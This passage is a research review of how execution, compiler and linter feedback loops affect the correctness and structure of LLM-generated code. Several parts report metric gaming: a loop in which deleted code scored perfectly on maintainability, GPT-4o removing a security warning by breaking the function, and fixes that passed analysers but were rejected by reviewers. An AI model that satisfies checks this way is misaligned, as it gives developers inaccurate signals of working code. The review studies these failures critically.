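The pass rate for individual tests can differ greatly from the pass rate for whole tasks. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pass@k*, ran Claude Code once on five SWE-bench Verified tasks from the astronomy library Astropy. Some of the hidden tests check the requested change, and the others check that existing behaviour still works.

| Task | Requested change | Existing behaviour | All tests | Solved |
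|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12907 | 2 of 2 | 13 of 13 | 100% | yes |
| 13033 | 0 of 1 | 20 of 20 | 95% | no |
| 13236 | 0 of 2 | 644 of 644 | 99.7% | no |
| 13398 | 0 of 4 | 63 of 68 | 88% | no |
| 13453 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 9 | 20% | no |

The agent passed an average of 80% of the tests per task, but it solved one of the five tasks, or 20%. Pooling all the tests gives a pass rate of 97% (744 of 764), because most of them come from one task.

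An agent that changed nothing would have scored higher on the 80% measure. By definition, the tests of existing behaviour pass on the original code, so an empty submission passes all of them and averages 93% across the five tasks. Five tasks from one project aren't enough to establish how good Claude Code is, and it had no permission to run code in this pilot. But this problem with how the score is calculated doesn't depend on the sample.

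A loop can raise a test-level score by repairing things it broke earlier, without completing the request. The 11-point gain in *RepoMod-Bench* is in the average test-level score, so it doesn't show how many more translations were complete.

Task-level scores also depend on which tests count. In Orlanski and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.5's best run passes 66.8% of checkpoints when only the core tests count, 28.1% when all the tests new to each checkpoint count, and 14.8% when tests from earlier checkpoints count too. Under the strictest rule, an early mistake can make every later checkpoint fail, even if the new features work.

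Jiang and colleagues also warn against counting tests instead of programs in the pass@k formula. A single program that passes four of ten tests would get a pass@5 of 0.976, despite failing the task.

### Missing runs, lucky runs and memorised answers

Crashes can make an agent's code look cleaner. Orlanski and colleagues count missing checkpoints as failures for correctness but leave them out of the quality averages. Suppose erosion in a long task goes 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 over five checkpoints, for an average of 0.5. If the agent crashes after the third checkpoint, only the first three values are averaged, and the result is 0.4.

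Missing checkpoints probably have little effect on the overall averages. The comparison with human code covers 2,869 agent checkpoints, and 15 models with 196 checkpoints each would give 2,940, so only about 2% seem to be missing. They could matter more for a model that crashes often. Comparing agents only at checkpoints that all of them reached, and reporting how many are missing, would address this.

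Scores from single runs are noisy. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of twelve setups ten times on the full benchmark. Each setup's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the variation persisted when they set the models' sampling temperature to zero, which should make the output repeatable. If each run has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2 ≈ 2.1 points, so a gap of 4 points could be due to chance. Averaging ten runs on each side reduces that margin to about 1.3 points.

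Lin and colleagues ran each agent once per task and arm, and most differences between the two arms were 1 to 3 points. They found no statistically significant benefit from execution but couldn't rule out a moderate one. A formal test confirmed that the arms were within 5 points of each other in only one of six comparisons.

Reporting only the best of several runs lets random variation bias the results upward. In their main results, Orlanski and colleagues report each model's best run, chosen by solve rate, and take the quality scores from that run. Averaging over all runs would avoid this bias.

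Contamination, when a model has seen the benchmark's tasks or solutions in training, also inflates pass rates. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. In one task, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes.

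Memorisation could bias a study of the loop. If a model remembers the fix for a task, its first draft is correct, which leaves the loop less to repair, and the draft may also have the structure of the human original. Both effects would make one-shot code look better than it would on a new task.

Tasks created after a model's training protect best against contamination. Kadam used programming contests held after July 1, 2026, and several techniques that had lowered correctness on an extended version of HumanEval did not clearly lower it on the contest problems. Contamination may explain the difference. Another possible explanation is that two of the models already solved about 96% of the HumanEval tasks in one shot, so almost any change in their scores had to be a decrease.

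## Experiments on single tasks: what running the code improves and what it costs

Most experiments with the write-run-fix loop use short, self-contained tasks and allow only a few rounds of repair. In these experiments, the loop clearly improves functional correctness. Its effect on code structure is much less certain because very few studies have measured the same code before and after repair.

### How much repair recovers

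*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) describes two early studies. Self-Debug, by Chen and colleagues, showed that language models could find and fix bugs in their own code when given execution results. Olausson and colleagues were more sceptical, finding that GPT-4 benefited substantially from repairing its own code but GPT-3.5 often failed to improve. They also counted the tokens used for repair, since a model could use the same tokens for fresh attempts.

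Arimbur's own experiment covers seven newer models. Each had up to five attempts at the 164 problems in HumanEval and at 257 problems from MBPP, another set of basic Python exercises. After a failure, the model received its previous program and the error message. All seven models improved on both benchmarks. These are the shares of problems that four of them had solved by each stage:

| Model | HumanEval: first attempt | One repair | Four repairs | MBPP: first attempt | One repair | Four repairs |
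|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1% | 73.2% | 76.8% | 55.6% | 66.9% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9% | 89.6% | 93.3% | 67.7% | 86.4% | 90.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.8% | 90.2% | 92.7% | 70.8% | 81.7% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.6% | 95.7% | 96.3% | 63.8% | 86.8% | 93.8% |

The first two repair rounds account for 76% to 95% of the total gain, depending on the model and benchmark.

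These figures probably overstate the loop's benefit slightly. The tests that produce the error messages also decide the final score, so there are no hidden tests to catch code that works only on the tested inputs. Some failures also had little to do with programming. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 17.1 points on HumanEval, the most of any model, but its first attempts sometimes failed because its reasoning text interfered with extracting the code.

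How often models repair their code depends heavily on the type of error. On HumanEval, the models repaired about 77% of undefined names and 66% of syntax errors, but only 45% of programs that ran and gave a wrong answer. An undefined-name error identifies the missing name, but when a program gives a wrong answer, the model has to work out which part of the logic is at fault. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* reports the same pattern on LeetCode-style problems, where models often fixed syntax errors and crashes quickly but still had difficulty fixing faults in the algorithm.

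*Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, examines how failing programs that are successfully repaired differ from those that aren't. The experiment tested GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four benchmarks, in Python and Java. Each model wrote five initial programs per task, and each failing program got up to ten repair attempts.

The first repair attempt produced 53% of the total gain in the share of tests passed. By then, the programs that would eventually recover were already 46 percentage points ahead of the rest. In about 38% of the unsuccessful cases, the model reproduced the same wrong program for ten attempts.

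Giving the model the full history of its revisions along with a critique, instead of the critique alone, made no significant difference to the overall recovery rate. On the hardest benchmark, a set of competition problems, the history lowered recovery by 7.5 points. It also raised the share of unsuccessful cases stuck on one wrong program to about 49%.

The best predictor of recovery was whether the model could already solve the task. A failing program was 36 times as likely to recover if at least one of the other initial programs for the same task had passed. This predictor correlated with recovery at 0.71, compared with 0.31 for the share of tests the failing program had initially passed. So a badly broken program for a task the model usually solves is a better candidate for repair than a nearly correct program for a task it cannot solve.

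This makes repeated sampling a serious alternative, because a fresh attempt will often succeed on exactly the tasks where repair works. Arimbur compared up to five attempts with repair to five independent samples on HumanEval:

| Model | Solved with repair | Solved with five samples | Tokens with repair | Tokens with five samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% | 195,000 | 219,000 |
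| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% | 112,000 | 231,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% | 155,000 | 255,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% | 102,000 | 223,000 |

Repair did as well as sampling or slightly better for three of the four models, and it used fewer tokens for all four. Part of the saving came from stopping the repair loop as soon as a program passed, while sampling always generated five programs per problem. Sampling would use fewer tokens if it also stopped at its first passing program. The two methods also used different temperature settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the error messages.

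*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes a placebo-controlled experiment with small code models. The survey attributes the benefit of feedback to the failing test, which gives the model a concrete counterexample, rather than to a second look at the problem.

### Feedback from a compiler

Compiler errors are particularly good feedback because they give a location and often a suggested fix. *Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026) tested how much they help in Rust, whose compiler rejects many programs whose C equivalents would compile. Seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.3 Codex, translated C libraries into Rust and wrote small command-line tools that used recently changed library functions.

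The researchers compared three arrangements. In one, the model received no feedback. In another, the compiler checked each finished program and returned its errors, for up to 15 or 20 rounds depending on the task. The last arrangement added checks while the model was still writing. A helper program filled the unfinished parts of the code with placeholders so that the ordinary compiler could check it. If the compiler found an error, the model started again with the error message in its prompt. Averaged over the 14 combinations of model and task, the results were:

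| Compiler feedback | Outputs with compiler errors | Outputs that pass the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9% | 26.4% |
| After each finished program | 20.7% | 59.5% |
| During writing as well | 13.1% | 63.0% |

Ordinary compiler feedback more than doubled the share of correct outputs, almost entirely by getting more programs to compile. Without feedback, 34.1% of outputs compiled and 26.4% passed the tests, so about 77% of the compiling programs were correct. With feedback after each finished program, 79.3% compiled and 59.5% passed, so about 75% of the compiling programs were correct. A program that compiles after repair is therefore about as likely to be correct as one that compiles immediately, but compiler feedback can't help with the quarter of compiling programs that fail the tests.

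Earlier feedback was also easier to act on. One mistake near the top of a file can trigger many later errors. Error reports averaged 13.8 messages when the check ran on a finished program and 5.5 when it ran during writing. The average time added by feedback fell from 233 to 135 seconds. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues measured compilation, correctness and speed, but not the structure of the resulting code.

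### Damage to correct programs

A loop with reliable tests doesn't change a correct program, because it stops when the tests pass. Without such tests, the model has to judge for itself whether the program needs fixing, and its judgement can be poor.

Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, studied this case with programs that people had submitted to C++ programming contests. They took 40 submissions for each of 20 problems, some correct and some not. A model looked for bugs and returned a revised program, which became the input for the next round. The model never received test results or earlier versions. After every round, the researchers ran hidden tests to calculate two rates:

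- the repair rate, α = P(next version is correct | current version is incorrect)
- the damage rate, β = P(next version is incorrect | current version is correct)

They also compared two ways of editing. The model either rewrote the whole file or replaced one passage to fix the single most important bug. With the sampling temperature at zero, the repair rates in runs that began with an incorrect program and the damage rates in runs that began with a correct one were:

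| Model and type of edit | Repair rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whole file | 10.1% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one passage | 2.3% | 29.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, whole file | 1.9% | 9.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one passage | 0.4% | 42.4% |

Suppose Gemini revises 100 programs, half of them initially correct. At these rates, a round of whole-file rewrites would repair 5 programs and break 8. A round of single-passage edits would repair 1 and break about 15.

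Some runs never settled on one program. In one example, Gemini removed a "+ 1" from a length calculation, although it wrote in its explanation that the "+ 1" belonged there, and put it back in the next round. Some of these runs alternated indefinitely between a correct and an incorrect program.

Wang-Lin and colleagues also found a pattern in Qwen's internal activations that corresponds to its judgement that code has a bug. When they suppressed this pattern, the model stopped editing, which preserved every correct program but left every incorrect one broken. Making the model less likely to edit doesn't make it better at telling correct programs from incorrect ones.

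Both models are small and neither is recent, so the damage rates are weak evidence of how often a current coding agent breaks working code. The experiment is more useful for showing what tests contribute to a loop. Tests help the model find bugs, and they also let the harness determine when to stop changing the program.

Work on formal specifications, which describe a problem in logic or in a planning language, supports the same conclusion. In *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), repair based on a language model's own diagnosis broke 1,006 of 8,559 initially correct specifications (11.8%) and did more harm than good overall. Repair based on a deterministic diagnosis broke 1.3%.

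Even with tests, a repair can make one test pass and another fail while the program as a whole still counts as a failure. *Benchmarking Code Improvement with Progressive, Adaptive, and Interactive Feedback* (2026) follows programs over up to ten rounds of feedback and measures whether repairs break tests that previously passed. The overall pass rate can hold steady or rise even as a model breaks behaviour that used to work. Wang-Lin and colleagues cite another 2026 study, by Gao and colleagues, that found such regressions common in loops that generate, test and revise code.

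### Style before and after repair

Very few experiments measure both correctness and structure. Kadam's review covers 628 studies of techniques for improving generated code, and only 70 of them measured any kind of quality besides the one their technique was meant to improve. Repair experiments that report structure before and after execution feedback are even rarer. Two recent studies come close, but neither isolates the effect of running the code.

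In *Perish or Flourish?*, Lang, Lang and colleagues (2026) tested repair in functional programming, a style that builds programs from functions and avoids changing stored values. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 (with reasoning turned off) write solutions to 721 LeetCode tasks in Haskell, OCaml and Scala. They counted a correct solution as clean if standard checkers for the language found no violations.

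They then tried two repair prompts. The short prompt asked the model to correct its solution and reminded it to use functional programming, but gave no test results. The guided prompt combined test results, warnings from static analysis and handwritten instructions for common problems. These are the numbers of correct solutions and the clean share among them:

| Model and language | Correct: original | Short prompt | Guided prompt | Clean: original | Short prompt | Guided prompt |
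|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, Haskell | 93 | 102 | 98 | 22% | 46% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5, OCaml | 68 | 78 | 85 | 63% | 78% | 87% |
| GPT-3.5, Scala | 118 | 117 | 139 | 61% | 75% | 79% |
| GPT-4o, Haskell | 196 | 204 | 209 | 46% | 48% | 56% |
| GPT-4o, OCaml | 261 | 272 | 266 | 61% | 92% | 78% |
| GPT-4o, Scala | 280 | 297 | 288 | 77% | 61% | 66% |
| GPT-5, Haskell | 287 | 301 | 295 | 45% | 58% | 63% |
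| GPT-5, OCaml | 376 | 396 | 391 | 44% | 87% | 91% |
| GPT-5, Scala | 420 | 431 | 433 | 57% | 62% | 60% |

Lang and colleagues interpret the results as a trade-off. They argue that the short prompt lets a model pass the tests by any means, including non-functional shortcuts, while the guided prompt makes the task harder by also requiring good style. The evidence for this is weak. In four of the nine combinations, the short prompt gives more correct solutions and the guided prompt gives a higher clean share, but the difference in correctness is only 4 to 9 solutions out of 721. Each model wrote only one initial solution per task, so differences this small could be due to chance. In three other combinations, the guided prompt does better on both measures.

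The comparison with the original programs is clearer, because the clean share rose in eight of the nine combinations with both prompts. The exception is GPT-4o in Scala, where it fell from 77% to 61% with the short prompt and to 66% with the guided one.

The second pass must have cleaned up many programs that already worked, because newly solved tasks are too few to explain the largest improvements. For GPT-5 in OCaml, the short prompt raised the clean share from 44% to 87%, but it raised the number of correct solutions by only 20, to 396. Adding 20 clean programs to the unchanged originals would have raised the clean share to only about 47%.

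Some of this cleaning was superficial, since most of the OCaml violations were readability issues flagged by a formatting tool, such as redundant semicolons and parentheses. The Haskell gains in correctness are doubtful. The pass rates reported elsewhere in the paper imply that GPT-5 started with about 305 correct Haskell solutions instead of 287, and GPT-3.5 with about 102 instead of 93. With those starting points, neither prompt improved correctness for either model.

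The experiment is good evidence that a model can tidy its code on a second pass when the prompt mentions style. It can't isolate the effect of test results, because the short prompt omits them and the guided prompt combines them with style advice.

*PROBE* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) tested six models on 1,651 contest problems in five languages. After a failure, the model received the compiler or runtime error, or a short notice that the tests had failed or the program had timed out, and it could revise its program twice. This execution feedback consistently improved correctness.

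The study also compares the length and cyclomatic complexity (CC) of correct programs with those of human solutions. For a problem where the human solutions have an average CC of h and the model's correct programs have an average of g, the complexity score is

score = ±(1 − e^(−(g − h)² / h)),

with a plus sign if the model's code is simpler and a minus sign if it is more complex. If h is 4, a program with a CC of 6 scores −0.63. A program with a CC of 10 scores −0.9999, and one with a CC of 100 scores practically the same. So the score can detect that repair made a simple program somewhat more complex, but it hardly changes if repair makes an already tangled program worse.

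The average also covers only problems for which the model wrote at least one correct program, so when feedback helps the model solve more problems, adding them can change the average even if the code for the other problems stays the same.

### Security over repeated revision

Security is one example of how a property that the tests don't check can change over many rounds of revision. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) had GPT-4o revise each of ten secure C and Java programs ten times under four kinds of prompt. The average number of vulnerabilities per program rose from 2.1 in the first round to 6.2 in the last three. The correlation between increases in complexity and increases in vulnerabilities was 0.64.

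This loop never returned execution results to the model. The prompts asked the model to add features or to make the code faster, more secure or just better. The prompts for new features led to 158 of the 387 vulnerabilities, and adding features would make the code more complex even if a careful programmer did it. The experiment therefore shows that unsupervised revision can introduce vulnerabilities into secure code, but it doesn't test the write-run-fix loop.

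*Does Fixing Break Security?* (Agyekum and Santos, 2026) found a smaller problem in a loop with automatic feedback. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large wrote configurations for cloud services and revised them up to five times in response to a syntax validator and a security analyser. The loop never deployed the configurations, so the models received no execution feedback.

In 13.8% of 5,968 runs, at least one security check passed in one version and failed in the next. Most of these cases were ambiguous. For example, a check for encrypted storage can pass for one storage unit and fail for another in the same configuration. When Agyekum and Santos counted only checks that went from passing everywhere to failing everywhere, the share of runs was 3.3%.

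They also point out that earlier studies of these loops report the best score reached so far, which can never fall, so such reversals don't show. In their own data, the share of checks passed fell from 83.4% in the fourth round to 82.6% in the fifth. Arimbur's cumulative pass rates can't fall either, but this matters less because the loop stops working on a problem once its tests pass.

### Do repairs pile up?

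The loop could plausibly make code messier. An error message or failed test usually concerns one piece of behaviour, so the model edits only the code responsible for it. Each repair can add another condition, as in the museum example, and the conditions accumulate over many rounds.

Some evidence suggests that repairs are local. In Lin and colleagues' experiments on real software issues, the commercial agents finished 54% to 66% of cases in a single edit. But execution feedback may not be the reason, since the agents located the faulty code more than 95% of the time whether or not they could run anything, and issues often need only a small edit.

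*ATLAS* (2026), a system that translates compiled programs back into a compiler's intermediate language, offers a less direct hint. Over five rounds of feedback, the share of translations that ran correctly rose from 56.9% to 94.5%, while their textual similarity to the reference version rose only from 50.9% to 51.4%. Small corrections could produce this result, but so could large rewrites that ended up equally far from the reference, because the measure doesn't compare each version with the one before.

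The evidence that repairs add structure is even weaker. A local edit can replace code instead of adding to it. In an example from Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, a Rust function keeps a reference to part of a message and then changes the message, which the compiler forbids. Storing a copy instead fixes the error by changing one line, without adding a branch.

Even when repaired code grows, the growth may be necessary. In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, programs that pass their tests tend to be longer and more explicitly structured than programs that fail, and they get better maintainability scores on average.

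It is also unclear whether larger edits would be better. Wang-Lin and colleagues found that single-passage edits damaged correctness more than whole-file rewrites did, and suggest that rewriting the whole file helps a model keep the logic consistent. Agyekum and Santos found the opposite association for security. The revisions that broke a check changed 2.6 times as much code as the others, and restructuring was the most common cause. Neither result establishes which kind of edit leaves code easier to maintain.

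So the accumulation of branches is still an inference. On a single short task the effect is probably small, since most successful repairs happen within two rounds. Two extra conditions might raise a function's cyclomatic complexity from 4 to 6, which few maintainers would notice.

The design of *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* would allow a direct test. A model wrote five programs for each task, and repair worked mainly where at least one of the other programs had already passed. Many tasks should therefore have both a program that passed immediately and one that passed after repair, written by the same model to the same specification. If repairs accumulate in the code, the repaired programs should have more branches and more duplication than those that needed none.

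## Experiments that add quality signals to the loop or to training

Test results carry no information about code structure, so one remedy is to provide it separately. A developer can ask for clean code in the prompt or add a static analyser's findings to the feedback the model receives. A company that trains models can reward code quality as well as passing tests.

These methods usually improve the quality they target. Kadam's review contains 737 entries, one for each technique that a study tested, and 561 of them show a gain in the targeted quality. Correctness also improved in 257 of those 561 entries, and it fell, stayed the same or varied in 143. The researchers didn't report correctness for the other 161. Side effects on other qualities are mostly unknown, since only 70 of the 628 studies measured any. A language model extracted these results from the papers, and a second coder disagreed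 with about a fifth of its judgements about whether a quality had improved, so the counts are approximate.

### Asking for clean code

The easiest method is to ask for better code in the prompt. Sun and colleagues tested this on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues from open-source projects. Three models worked on the issues through an open-source agent, SWE-agent, with prompts and feedback that asked for better quality. According to Kadam, the prompts had an unstable effect, so a team can't count on such an instruction to improve real patches. The experiment covered only this type of task and didn't hold compute equal across setups.

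Other prompting studies in Kadam's review found trade-offs between quality and correctness. In one, GPT-4o wrote code with fewer Pylint warnings and lower complexity when the prompt told it to act as a developer who "follows best coding practices for maintainability", but slightly less of the code was correct. Showing the model solved examples raised correctness the most but added code smells. On RACE, a benchmark that states its quality requirements in the prompt, almost every model scored near zero when a program had to be correct and meet five requirements at once. On longer tasks, Orlanski and colleagues found that quality instructions made agents' code cleaner at the start but didn't slow its later decline.

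### Linter findings as feedback

A linter can give the model something more specific than general advice. Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025), in *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, tested this with GPT-4o on PythonSecurityEval, a benchmark of 470 Python tasks. Although the benchmark is about security, about 90% of the problems in the first drafts concerned something else. After the first draft, the loop works like this:

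1. Bandit checks the program for security problems, Pylint checks everything else, and the harness runs the task's tests.
2. The harness selects one, two, three, five or all of the findings, depending on the experiment, and favours the severe ones.
3. It inserts a description of each selected finding into the code at the relevant line. If the program failed its tests, the prompt also includes the error details.
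4. GPT-4o returns a complete revised program.
5. The harness keeps the revision if it scores at least as well as the current version.
6. The next round starts from the version that the harness kept. The loop ends after ten rounds at most.

The score, which Blyth and colleagues call fitness, combines the findings with the tests:

f(S) = −(sum of the weights of all findings) if program S passes every test, and −∞ otherwise.

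Each Pylint finding has a weight of 3 and each Bandit finding has a weight of 10 to 30, so one severe vulnerability outweighs nine missing docstrings. Failing a test outweighs any number of findings. When both versions fail the tests, the harness keeps the one with the lower total weight.

These are the shares of programs with at least one finding of each type, before and after the loop, along with the share that pass their tests:

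| | One finding per round | Five per round | All at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security (Bandit) | 43.8% → 15.3% | 44.6% → 14.9% | 44.7% → 14.3% |
| Readability (Pylint convention) | 85.6% → 32.6% | 85.8% → 11.4% | 84.2% → 12.3% |
| Reliability (Pylint warning) | 59.1% → 21.7% | 57.1% → 13.1% | 54.6% → 10.8% |
| Maintainability (Pylint refactor) | 15.5% → 3.5% | 13.1% → 1.3% | 15.4% → 2.9% |
| Errors (Pylint error) | 20.8% → 15.5% | 20.6% → 13.6% | 20.4% → 14.5% |
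| Passes all tests | 36.8% → 47.5% | 37.2% → 47.5% | 38.2% → 47.8% |

Fixing one finding per round worked worst, probably because ten rounds weren't enough. Programs fixed this way still had about a 20% chance of improving in the last round. With more findings per round, many programs stopped improving after the third or fourth round.

The model received the details of failed tests as well as the linter findings, so the correctness gain of about 10 points doesn't show that the findings help a model write correct code. The share of correct programs also couldn't have fallen, because the harness never replaces a passing program with a failing one and the final score uses the same tests. The results for linter findings have a similar problem, because Bandit and Pylint both guide the loop and score its output.

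Most of the readability gain is superficial. GPT-4o fixed every unused import and between 83% and 89% of missing docstrings. Pylint's refactor messages are more closely related to code structure, but only about 15% of the first drafts had any. Three types of finding became more common during the loop, including "too many branches", which Pylint reports by default when a function has more than 12. This is a small piece of direct evidence that revisions can add branches even as the total number of findings falls. The loop combined linter and test feedback, so the result doesn't show which of them caused the increase.

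An example in the paper also shows why the tests have to take priority. GPT-4o had written a function that counts the rows in a database table. Bandit warned that the function inserted the table's name directly into the query, which can let an attacker alter the query. GPT-4o replaced the name with a placeholder:

```python
cursor.execute("SELECT COUNT(*) FROM ?", (table_name,))
```

The change removed the warning but broke the function, although Blyth and colleagues describe the problem as resolved. The function uses SQLite, where a placeholder can stand for a value but not for a table name. Every call now causes a syntax error, which the function catches and prints, so it never returns a count. A test with a real table would reveal this immediately.

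Using a second analyser gives some idea of how much a result depends on the tool that scores it. Kadam describes an earlier loop by Alrashedy and colleagues, who gave GPT-4 feedback from Bandit on the same benchmark. The share of programs flagged as vulnerable fell from 40.2% to 7.4% with Bandit and from 17.9% to 7.7% with CodeQL. Security improved by both measures, but the gain was about 33 percentage points with Bandit, the tool in the loop, and about 10 with CodeQL.

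### Static analysis among five loops

Ravi, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026), in *LLMLOOP*, built a system for Java that runs five loops in sequence, with static analysis in the middle. They tested it with GPT-4o mini on the 164 problems of HumanEval-X, a version of HumanEval for several programming languages. Each loop could make up to five attempts. The hidden tests gave these averages over ten runs:

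| Stage | What the model receives | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | The task | 117.5 |
| Loop 1: compilation | Compiler errors | 125.3 |
| Loop 2: supplied tests | Failed tests and crash traces | 130.4 |
| Loop 3: static analysis | Violations that PMD found | 130.5 |
| Loops 4 and 5, with tests the model wrote | Failed tests, then gaps in the tests | 132.5 |
| Loops 4 and 5, with tests from EvoSuite, a test generator | The same kinds of feedback | 132.6 |

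Much of the order of the loops is unavoidable. The code has to compile before the tests can run, so the first loop runs again after every change. Loop 5 uses mutation testing, which makes small deliberate errors in the program and checks whether the tests catch them. This works only if the tests pass on the unaltered program, so loop 4 has to come before loop 5. When a test that the model wrote fails in loop 4, the model may change the program, the test or both.

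The static analysis loop raised the number of solved problems by an average of 0.1, with a standard deviation of about 3 between runs, so it had no measurable effect on correctness. Ravi and colleagues don't report how many violations PMD found before or after the loop, so we don't know whether it made the code tidier.

Static analysis also comes before loop 4, where the model can change the program again, and the described procedure doesn't include another PMD run after that. A system meant to deliver clean code could run the analyser after the other loops and then repeat the tests.

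### Comparing methods with the same number of calls

Blyth and colleagues allowed up to ten repair calls per program and compared the result with a first draft. Writing ten programs and choosing the best might have produced some of the same improvement. Kadam tested this by re-evaluating ten techniques on four models: Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, and two versions of Google's open model Gemma 4. Kadam limited each technique to 1, 4, 8 or 16 calls per task and ran every configuration three times.

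The baseline was repeated sampling, or best-of-n. To choose among the n programs, the harness first ran the example tests from the task description, then picked the program with the lowest weighted count of analyser findings.

Kadam's analyser loop follows the design of Blyth and colleagues. In each round, the model receives up to three findings, security problems first. The harness keeps a revision only if it passes the example tests and has fewer findings.

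The table shows the results for Gemma 4 31B, the larger Gemma model. Methods that need only one call per program used the rest of their budget to generate more samples, then chose among them with the same rule as best-of-four. Lower values are better for the first two measures, and higher values are better for the rest. The last two columns give the percentage of problems solved on HumanEval+ (HumanEval with the extended test suite) and on programming contests held after July 1, 2026.

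| Method | Issues per 1,000 lines | Cognitive complexity | Judge's rating (1–5) | HumanEval+ | New contests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 26.5 | 9.8 | 3.74 | 96.1 | 27.7 |
| Best-of-four | 19.2 | 8.9 | 4.48 | 94.0 | 29.1 |
| Analyser loop | 10.2 | 9.0 | 3.94 | 86.1 | 28.5 |
| Quality instruction | 24.7 | 8.9 | 4.03 | 98.0 | 28.1 |
| Plan before code | 23.6 | 9.0 | 4.03 | 85.6 | 30.6 |
| Self-critique | 24.6 | 9.2 | 4.21 | 85.0 | 26.2 |
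| Separate reviewer | 23.1 | 8.8 | 4.16 | 92.3 | 28.8 |
| Retrieved guidelines and examples | 20.1 | 8.6 | 4.16 | 86.4 | 28.9 |

The analyser loop leaves about half as many issues as best-of-four, but its code is no less complex and the judge, Claude Opus 5.5, rates it half a point lower. The other models show the same pattern. The loop leaves 7.5 to 10.5 fewer issues per 1,000 lines than best-of-four, and the judge's rating is 0.17 to 0.54 points lower. The issue count favours the loop because it comes from SonarQube, which in this setup imports reports from the same analysers that guide the loop.

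The judge compared the loop's code with best-of-four, so its verdict doesn't mean that analyser feedback made the code worse. On three of the four models, the judge rated the loop's code higher than code from a single call. Kadam and an engineer at the same company also rated a sample of programs, without knowing which method had produced them. They saw a smaller difference than the judge did, rating the loop's code 0.14 points below best-of-four on average, with a margin of error of about 0.26.

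Kadam also compared best-of-four with the prompting and revision methods on four measures that the selection rule doesn't use: cognitive complexity, the judge's rating and two security benchmarks that run the code. With four models, this gives 16 comparisons per method. Best-of-four was better or statistically indistinguishable in 13 to 16 of them, depending on the method. Much of these methods' apparent gain over a single call therefore comes from having several programs to choose from.

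The results with a budget of one call support this, because there is nothing to select. With one call, a quality instruction increased issues by 4.0 to 7.1 per 1,000 lines on all four models and barely changed complexity. However, the tasks already named a quality requirement, so this tested adding a second instruction.

In a broader comparison, Kadam ran 66 published techniques on Gemma 4 31B. Only one beat best-of-n at its main target by more than the margin of error, and 22 were worse. With 66 comparisons, chance alone would produce one or two such wins.

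These comparisons concern quality feedback and don't isolate the effect of running the code. But they suggest that a team able to make several model calls should try best-of-n sampling before it builds a more elaborate loop. However, Gemma 4 31B's score on HumanEval+ fell from 96.1% to 90.9% when best-of-n used 16 samples instead of one. Kadam suggests that a larger pool more often contains a minimal program that passes the examples, has few findings and fails the hidden tests.

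### What the analyser loop costs in correctness

On HumanEval+, the analyser loop's solve rate was 9.94 points lower than a single call's with Gemma 4 31B, 6.17 points lower with Claude Opus 5.5 and 5.05 points lower with the smaller Gemma model. It was 3.59 points higher with gpt-oss-120b, the weakest of the four models on this benchmark. The losses occurred even though revisions had to pass the few example tests in the task description.

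On the new contests, no method's score differed from that of a single call by more than the margin of error (about 6 points) on any model. A smaller loss is therefore possible, but a loss of 10 points would have been visible. The two earlier explanations, contamination and starting scores near the maximum, apply here too.

Neither explanation easily accounts for Opus 5.5's lower score with analyser feedback on DeepSWE, a set of longer tasks in real repositories. DeepSWE's developers released the tasks about a month after the model's training data ended, and it solved 75.2% of them in a single run, well short of the maximum. With analyser feedback between four runs, it solved 66.2%. Planning, self-critique and retrieval also lowered its score by 7 to 8 points. None of the three open models clearly did worse, but they solved fewer than 20% of the tasks to begin with. The analyser loop may therefore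 lower a strong model's score on repository work, even though it didn't do so in the contests.

### Better scores without better code

A model can remove a warning without solving the problem behind it. In Kadam's example, a loop gave several models feedback from 14 quality metrics. Deleted code received a perfect maintainability score, and the researchers had to discard the rounds in which the code disappeared.

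Many bad fixes look plausible and are harder to notice than such a collapse. In a study of the CORE system, human reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that had passed CodeQL's checks. After a second model ranked the candidates, reviewers still rejected 48%. Another system, CodeCureAgent, repairs SonarQube warnings and accepts a change only if the project still builds, the tests pass, and the warning disappears without a new one. Its developers found that it would have accepted 249 incorrect fixes without these checks.

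Security scanners have a particular blind spot, because they mostly look for dangerous code that is present. Consider this invented function, where `REPORTS` is the full path of a folder:

```python
def read_report(name):
    path = (REPORTS / name).resolve()
    if not path.is_relative_to(REPORTS):
        raise ValueError("outside the reports folder")
    return path.read_text()
```

The check in the middle stops a user from requesting a file elsewhere on the computer. Without it, the function still works for every ordinary report and has a lower cyclomatic complexity (CC). A scanner that searches for risky calls would find none in either version.

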